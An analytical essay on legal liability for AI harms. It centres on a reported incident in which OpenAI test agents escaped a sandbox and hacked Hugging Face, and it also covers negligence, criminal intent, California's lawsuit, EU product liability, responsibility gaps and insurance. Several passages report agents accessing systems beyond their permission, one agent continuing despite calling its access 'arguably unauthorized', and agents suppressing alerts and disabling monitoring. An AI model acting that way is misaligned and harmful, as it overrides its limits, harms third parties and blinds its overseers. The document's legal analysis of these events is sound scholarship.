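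OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it left those guardrails off to measure the models' full hacking ability, which a filter would have hidden. This is a good reason to let agents attack the practice software, but a weaker reason for not watching them, since a monitor can alert a person without interrupting the agent.

OpenAI also says that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. Common practice helps a defendant, but it is not a complete defence. In 1932 Hand's court heard a case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

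Hugging Face would then have to show that reasonable care would have prevented its loss. OpenAI's finding about its guardrails also helps here, provided that somebody would have acted on the warning in time. OpenAI might reply that the agents' own choices were the real cause. A defendant can sometimes escape liability when another person's unexpected act comes between the defendant's carelessness and the harm, but the law does not treat an AI agent as a person. A sandbox is also meant to prevent attacks by agents, so it would be hard to call such an attack unexpected.

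The jury could still reduce the award for any carelessness by Hugging Face. If Hugging Face lost $10 million and the jury assigned it 10% of the fault, OpenAI would pay $9 million. The agents relied partly on flaws in Hugging Face's systems that nobody had known about, and failing to fix an unknown flaw is seldom careless.

The outside investigation does not settle whether OpenAI was careless. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Most of the public evidence about those safeguards therefore comes from OpenAI, though a court could demand the evidence that has not been made public.

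### What a published threshold proves

In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that a careful developer would have foreseen this general kind of harm. The exact way it happened does not have to be foreseeable. A company can foresee something that has never happened, so the attack could be foreseeable even if it was "unprecedented", as OpenAI called it. OpenAI's 2025 framework described models that could carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A claimant may use a company's own statements against it, so OpenAI could not easily argue that nobody had imagined an AI system breaking into a company.

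The threshold does not show that OpenAI expected these agents to escape from this test; the warnings in May are better evidence of that. A claimant also cannot rely on OpenAI's conclusion that Astra might have reached the Critical level, because OpenAI reached it in August about a different model.

A company's own policy does not set the legal standard. If OpenAI broke one of its own rules, a jury could treat that as evidence of carelessness, but not as conclusive proof, because the company may have promised more than the law requires. Following a weak policy is no defence if a reasonable developer would have done more.

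A claimant could not use OpenAI's pauses and new monitoring to prove that it was negligent before the accident. California's rules of evidence exclude later precautions for that purpose, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. Many courts are more willing to admit an investigation's findings about what went wrong, so a claimant might be able to use the August reports.

Publishing no thresholds would protect a company less than its lawyers might hope, because liability depends on what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, and AISI and rival companies have published many warnings about hacking by AI. A developer with no threshold would also have to explain why it had never thought about the danger. But a threshold helps to prove what the company actually knew. In California, a claimant can win punitive damages by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that a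 defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. A developer that writes down a danger and carries on regardless therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that never looked for dangers, unless the law rewards looking, for example with a safe harbour.

### Liability without carelessness

For some activities, defendants are liable for the harm they cause even if they took care. In the 1860s John Rylands, an English mill owner, had a reservoir built over disused mine shafts. The water burst through them and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless, though his contractors had. The House of Lords decided in 1868 that he had to pay anyway, because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped.

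This sounds a lot like an agent in a sandbox, but English courts have since narrowed the rule. It now covers only exceptionally dangerous things that escape from one person's land and cause a foreseeable kind of damage to another's. OpenAI's models stayed on its own computers and sent commands to Hugging Face's, so a judge would have to stretch the meaning of both "escape" and "land" to apply it. Australia's highest court abolished the separate rule in 1994 and now treats such cases as negligence.

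American law has a broader version that covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Courts in California consider how likely and how serious the harm is, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger. Few organisations test AI systems that can attack well-defended networks, and the harm could be severe. However, the doctrine developed for physical injury and physical damage, and Hugging Face suffered little of either.

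Another difficulty is that evidence that strengthened a negligence claim would weaken a strict liability claim, and vice versa, though Hugging Face could make both. OpenAI looks negligent because ordinary precautions would have caught the agents. If that is right, reasonable care can make the testing safe, so it is not abnormally dangerous. As models improve, an agent might get past the best controls anyone had. A negligence claim would then probably fail, and the argument for strict liability would be at its strongest.

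Product liability can also apply when the maker was not careless. In California, once a claimant shows that a product's design caused an injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which would greatly help a claimant who cannot see inside a model. People who were not customers can also sue. But the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt, and OpenAI had reduced that model's refusals for the test. Product liability also does not normally cover purely financial losses.

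Suppose instead that a dental practice buys access to Larch, and Larch breaks into a nearby clinic's network while looking for a missing file and shuts down a machine that a patient needs, injuring the patient. Because Larch is now sold commercially and the injury is physical, the patient has a much better claim than Hugging Face does, even if Larch's developer tested it more carefully than OpenAI tested its prototype. A court would still have to decide whether an AI model counts as a product, which American law has not settled.

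### Why nobody may have committed a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. California's version requires someone to act knowingly. Neither law requires a wish to do damage, so a student who breaks into a university's server to steal exam answers commits a crime even if he takes care not to damage anything.

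It therefore makes little legal difference that the agents were only trying to pass a test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The same would be true of the student. OpenAI is protected because, as far as anyone has shown, no person there intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

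One agent came close to showing the missing intent when it wrote, while discussing a stolen login, that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and then carried on. If an employee had written that, a prosecutor could use it against the company, because the law can attribute an employee's state of mind to an employer. The law has no established way to do this with the text a model produces while it reasons, and a court might not accept that such text shows a state of mind.

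A prosecutor would have to look for intent among the staff. A charge would be much easier to bring if a manager had known that agents were breaking into other companies' computers and had let them continue. The same might be true if a manager had been almost sure of it and deliberately avoided finding out. OpenAI's account is less serious: one team knew about the message board, but the people handling the July outage did not. That may be negligent, but negligence is not enough for these offences. Hugging Face could bring a civil claim under the federal act for losses of at least $5,000, but it would also have to prove intent.

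### California's suit

Hugging Face may not want to sue anyone. In July its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. A state can sue even if the victim does not. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and of breaking its internal policies. No court has tested these allegations.

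One of the suit's two claims is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure sandboxes. To win on deception, he would have to show that people were likely to be misled, but not that OpenAI meant to mislead them. OpenAI could argue that its statements were accurate, or too general for anyone to rely on. A general statement such as "we take safety seriously" is harder to disprove than a specific one such as "we monitor every test."

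Bonta also objects to the agents' access to other people's systems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint mentions non-public data that OpenAI's models allegedly accessed from Australian government websites in June.

The other claim is public nuisance, which traditionally covers things like a blocked road or a polluted river. The state has to show unreasonable interference with something a community shares. An attack on one company does not obviously qualify, so California relies on the wider danger that continued testing poses, including to power grids and hospitals. It argues that the possible harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

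American courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, refusing to extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. California's suit concerns what OpenAI does in its own tests, so it does not depend on a sale. The lead-paint decision also helps Bonta because it depended on what the companies knew, and OpenAI has published much about what it knew.

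Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which would hardly trouble OpenAI. But a court might count each misleading statement that reached the public. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

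The orders could matter more than the money, because a judge could require particular isolation or monitoring before OpenAI ran another test. The company could not rewrite that safety boundary. The judge would need technical advice, and California would have to persuade the judge that the danger was continuing despite OpenAI's changes. On that question, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

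OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK points out that the higher figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that opened a forbidden web page might count as one loss of control, and so might the whole attack on Hugging Face. The dates also matter, because incidents before July could show that OpenAI had been warned, while later ones could show only that the danger continued.

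Bonta says that OpenAI refused to give him details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If so, even a state attorney general had trouble getting the records. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI". He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

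Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter the following Sunday. The newsletter was a political statement and added nothing to the case. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was due in mid-December at the earliest.

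### Suits over chatbots

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, helped mass shooters, and addicted children. It also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable, on the grounds that he chose which features to release. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and reports penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. These allegations are untested too. OpenAI says it keeps training ChatGPT to recognise distress and direct people to help, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026).

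Florida's difficulties are almost the reverse of those in the Hugging Face case. ChatGPT is sold commercially, and tort law was made to address death and injury. But the harm always involves a person's actions, so Florida has to show that the chatbot's answers affected what that person did. In the Hugging Face case, no human attacker came between the AI and the harm, and logs record many of the steps, but it is uncertain whether a court will compensate that kind of loss.

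A person who never used an AI product may still sue its developer over a user's conduct, as a woman is doing in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that the chatbot worsened a user's delusions and helped him plan violence before the police arrested him. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, which usually applies when someone lends a car or a gun to a person who is obviously unfit to have it. She would have to show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that this user was dangerous, which depends on what OpenAI's systems recorded about him and whether anyone reviewed those records.

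### Europe's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and classifies software, including AI, as a product, which American courts are still debating. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless.

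Several of the new rules suit AI well. A court deciding whether a product is defective can consider the product's ability to learn after release and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. If the injured person has a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective until the developer proves otherwise. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A contract with the customer cannot remove the developer's liability.

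A developer can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The defence could matter for AI, since researchers often find a dangerous ability only months after a model's release. A published threshold would weaken the defence. If Larch's developer had listed autonomous hacking as a danger to test for, it would have trouble showing that nobody could have discovered the danger.

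Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for property or data used only for work. If Larch wiped a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them. Hugging Face could not claim, because it is a company. Its customers would probably get nothing either, because the agents copied data instead of destroying it. The directive also would not cover an internal prototype tested only in an American laboratory, because the prototype would not be on the European market.

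The European Commission proposed another law in 2022 that might have helped a company in Hugging Face's position. The AI Liability Directive would have applied to claims based on fault and allowed courts to order developers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, the court would have presumed that the breach caused that behavior unless the defendant showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

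A European company that an AI agent attacks therefore has to rely on the law of its own country. In most European countries, the company must prove fault, using whatever evidence the national courts will order the developer to produce. French law is more favourable to the victim because it makes people liable without fault for damage done by things in their keeping. French courts developed that rule from the civil code largely for machines and cars, and would have to decide whether it also covers an AI agent running on a computer on another continent.

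## How should responsibility be divided among developer, checker, deployer and user?

A court can make a company pay for what its AI system did, but that doesn't settle whether anyone deserves the blame. The philosopher and former programmer Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody does. One of his examples is an office lift that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. His argument goes roughly like this:

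1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
3. People often can't supervise it, because it works too fast, has better information than they do, or would cost too much to watch.
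4. So nobody has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.

Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, so it will have to find a way to deal with the gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents. The developer can't predict what an agent will do, and neither can the user who wrote the prompt, since the agent may make a mistake or follow instructions someone else has planted.

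The usual reply is that people are responsible for choosing to build and release the machine. They need to know how often it fails to make that choice. Matthias dismisses the fact that a lift nearly always works well, because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. If Larch does something forbidden in one task out of 10,000, its developer can't predict which task will go wrong, but it can expect about 1,000 violations a day from 10 million daily tasks and decide not to release Larch until the rate is lower. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that a maker might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, though he calls this a different point. It is the main point for a safety boundary, because the boundary governs what people may build and release.

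This reply doesn't remove the gap entirely, because a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still cause harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss an argument by Simpson and Müller that this is nothing new, since bridges sometimes collapse even though nobody did anything wrong. Society accepts such collapses if engineers have made the risk as low as they can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while nobody has settled what it means for AI. If they are right, part of the gap comes from the lack of a standard, and better verification would shrink the gap.

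*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a "mirage". It argues that today's AI systems can't bear responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate them. The conclusion doesn't follow. If a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, the vehicle isn't to blame, and its operator may not be either.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the gap is really four gaps, with different causes:

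| Gap | Their example |
|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody deserves blame | A road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability: people can't explain their own decisions | A doctor who can't tell a patient why an AI system reached its diagnosis |
| Public accountability: officials can't explain theirs to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI system |
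| Active responsibility: people don't see preventing harm as their job, or can't do it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits |

This seems more useful than asking whether "the" gap exists, because closing one gap can leave the others open. Compulsory insurance would pay the crash victim but would not help the doctor explain anything. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations had culpability gaps long before AI, because so many people contribute to each decision. OpenAI's July incident fits this description, because one team saw the warning signs in May and other people handled the July outage. Matthias has turned to the power of companies, telling The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling the likes of Google and Apple.

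### Blame falls on the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, found that after accidents with automated systems, blame tends to fall on the human operator, who may have had little control. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

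One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. American news reports concentrated on the pilots and gave less attention to the fact that Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had started replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. Long hours of watching an autopilot also leave pilots out of practice when they have to take over.

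In another case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her correctly, and Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is, and she studied public blame rather than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample in which the manufacturer was blamed, after its radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public heard about those accidents only after months of inquiries, and the technicians couldn't tell that the machine had malfunctioned.

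Many plans for controlling AI agents rely on a person to approve risky actions. If Larch sends an employee 2,000 requests in an eight-hour shift, she has about 14 seconds for each. If she approves a bad one, her name will be in the log, but the manager who set her workload had much more control over the outcome. An approver should carry responsibility only if she had the information, time and authority to refuse.

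### What should passing a check change?

A developer that passes an outside check would like some protection from lawsuits in return. A legislature could offer one of three forms of protection. A safe harbour would block claims altogether. Under a presumption of due care, the court would assume that the developer had been careful unless the claimant showed otherwise. The weakest form would let the developer use the check as evidence, which a jury would weigh along with everything else.

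Under American law, a regulator's approval can shield the maker of a medical product from injury claims, but it does not always do so. Charles Riegel was injured when a balloon catheter burst in his artery during an operation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled that this approval blocked his claims under state law. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug in a dangerous way. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court let her keep the damages a jury had awarded for the label's inadequate warning.

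The main legal reason for the difference is that Congress had overridden state requirements for medical devices but not for medicines. There were also practical differences. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing a device like Riegel's, and devices that reach the market through a much quicker review don't get the same protection. Medtronic could not change the approved design without permission, whereas Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA. The Court held that a drug's manufacturer is always responsible for its label.

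An AI developer is much more like Wyeth. It can change its model, filters and monitoring at any time, and it usually learns of a new danger before any verifier. Even Medtronic's protection covered only devices that met the FDA's requirements, so an AI developer with similar protection should lose it if its system departs from the version the verifier examined.

California considered all three options while drafting Senate Bill 813, on independent verification organisations. The first version offered almost complete immunity. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have protected the developer, the deployer and the user from claims for injury or property damage, unless their misconduct was intentional. The committee imagined a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on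 the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could have recovered nothing from the company or the developer, and the certifier would have risked only its official status.

In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption of due care, for developers only. By January 2026 the bill's summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included the presumption, although an older cost estimate in the same document still mentioned it. The governor signed the final text on 9 September 2026, and it contains neither the immunity nor the presumption. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from developing, modifying or using AI. Failing to meet such a standard doesn't by itself make anyone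 liable. The state has until 2028 to set its criteria for verifiers, so the clause may not matter in court for some time.

The choice affects what a developer does after it has passed. Suppose that Larch's developer finds a flaw that creates a 5% chance of a $100 million accident, and that repairing it would cost $3 million. The repair is worth $5 million to society, so the developer ought to make it. Suppose also that victims would win 80% of the time if the certificate were only evidence, and 40% of the time against a presumption:

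| Effect of the certificate | Expected liability without the repair | Does the $3 million repair pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 5% × 80% × $100 million = $4 million | Yes |
| Presumption of due care | 5% × 40% × $100 million = $2 million | No |
| Safe harbour | $0 | No |

The percentages are invented, and a presumption could be much weaker than this. Under the 2025 amendment, any contrary evidence the court accepted could have overcome it. But a safe harbour removes the financial reason for the repair whatever the percentages are.

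The best argument for a safe harbour is that it gives developers a reason to be audited. An audit can turn up damaging facts that a claimant may later use, and Senate Bill 813 leaves audits voluntary, so a cautious lawyer might advise against having one. But a state that wants audits can require them, as Illinois has done, without taking away victims' claims. If legislators feel they must offer something, they could protect a developer from punitive damages for dangers that it found, disclosed and was repairing, while victims would still get compensation.

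### Harm that no company could pay for

Liability works badly as a deterrent when the harm is larger than the company. Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

A developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than it has, so the expected cost to the developer is only

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million.

If a safeguard that removed the danger cost $500 million, society should want it but the developer's shareholders should not, even if the courts worked perfectly and the victims could prove every part of their case.

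Weil, the critic of developer-paid verifiers, proposed a remedy in his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He would have courts add punitive damages in smaller cases, to cover the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to insure or pay for. In the example, $900 million of the expected cost is missing. Suppose the same carelessness has a one-in-10 chance of causing a $10 million accident first. A court could then charge $9 billion for that accident, since

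0.1 × $9 billion = $900 million.

The developer could afford this, and it would now have a reason to buy the $500 million safeguard.

This is clever, but the court has to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, which is the number analysts know least about. It also works only if a smaller accident happens. If the probability of that smaller accident were one in 200, the award would have to be $180 billion, which the developer doesn't have. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. An award of $9 billion would be 900 times the compensation, so courts might strike it down even if a statute authorised it.

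Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. Developers would then pay for the risk through premiums before anything went wrong. If the developer had to buy $100 billion of cover on top of its own assets, the expected cost it faced would double to $200 million, which is only a fifth of the true figure. Nobody could sell it cover for the full $1 trillion, because the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about $700 billion of capital in total in 2024.

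### What insurers will cover

Insurers have been moving away from AI risks much smaller than that. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the industry, to exclude generative AI from their general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, wrote an "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which is less than a five-hundredth of the damage that Amodei fears from a botnet. One of the newspaper's sources thought OpenAI's cover was much lower.

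Insurers worry less about a single large loss than about many customers having the same loss at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses use Larch, and each has a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million because of it. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost always pay between $70 million and $130 million, and can set a sensible price. But all 10,000 businesses use the same model. If a single flaw has a 1% yearly chance of hitting all of them together, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion in a year when that happens.

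In 2025, by contrast, some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, through a start-up called Armilla. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit. This suggests that a lower premium would be a better reward for passing a check than immunity. An insurer that relied on a lenient verifier would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to find out which verifiers are reliable.

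For the largest risks, governments sometimes organise the insurance themselves. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors, about 95 of them, contribute up to roughly $166 million per reactor:

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16 billion.

Liability stops at that limit, and Congress decides whether to provide more. The scheme pays victims quickly, but compensation for the Fukushima accident is already several times the American limit.

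Kierans and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, with a cap on liability for developers that a federal body has certified, which they think would encourage developers to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. The cap would also weaken deterrence. If it were $16 billion, the developer's expected cost in the earlier example would fall from $100 million to $16 million. A nuclear operator whose reactor melts down pays the same contribution to the pool as every other operator. It also loses the reactor, but most of the pressure to be careful comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a reactor down. No American agency has comparable power over AI models, and Congress should not cap AI companies' liability until it has created an agency that does.

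A pool for AI would also have few members. If five developers each promised $20 billion, they could raise $100 billion, a tenth of the loss in the example. The developers would still have a strong interest in one another's safety, and they are better placed than most outsiders to judge it.

### One break-in and four parties

Suppose a verifier certifies Larch with two safeguards. Larch refuses requests for cyberattacks, and a person approves every connection to an outside network. A software company builds an IT-support agent on Larch, finds the safeguards inconvenient, retrains the model to refuse less, and switches off the approval step. One of its customers, a private investigator, tells the agent to break into a clinic's network and copy a patient's file. While breaking in, the agent wrecks the clinic's servers, and the clinic loses $10 million.

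The fairest division follows what each party could see and change:

| Party | What it did | Share of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator (user) | Ordered the break-in | 50% |
| Software company (deployer) | Removed both safeguards and didn't test the result | 40% |
| Larch's developer | Let customers switch off the approval step and didn't check who had | 10% |
| Verifier | Certified only the original version, and said so | 0% |

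A jury could reasonably pick other numbers, but the facts that would change them matter more. If the developer's logs had recorded the agent attacking other networks for three weeks, the developer's share should be much larger. Under nuclear law, an operator is liable for harm that other people cause if its own security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues think AI developers should answer for misuse in the same way. The verifier should pay something if its certificate claimed that customers couldn't switch off the approval step and the verifier had never tried to do so. The European courts that dealt with faulty breast implants similarly made a certifier's liability depend on what it should have noticed.

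The certificate should count very little in the software company's favor, since it describes a system the company wasn't using. It helps the developer somewhat more, as evidence that Larch was reasonably safe when the developer released it.

The investigator owes $5 million but has only $200,000. In California a victim can collect all of its economic losses from any party at fault, and the parties who can pay then share the shortfall in proportion to their fault. The software company and the developer would therefore split the missing $4.8 million four to one, bringing their total payments to $7.84 million and $1.96 million. This is hard on the developer, which bore only a tenth of the fault, but otherwise the loss would fall on the clinic, which had no say in any of these decisions. The rule also gives developers a reason to find out who their customers are and whether they are insured.

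European laws differ somewhat on who is responsible for an altered model. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. A patient injured by the altered Larch could therefore claim against the software company. If the company had retrained Larch through the developer's service, the patient could also claim against the developer, arguing that the change was within the developer's control.

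Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Larch, that would be 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The software company might need only 10²⁰ operations to train away Larch's refusals, which is 200,000 times less, so it would generally not count as the provider. A better test would be whether the change removed a safeguard that the certificate relied on.
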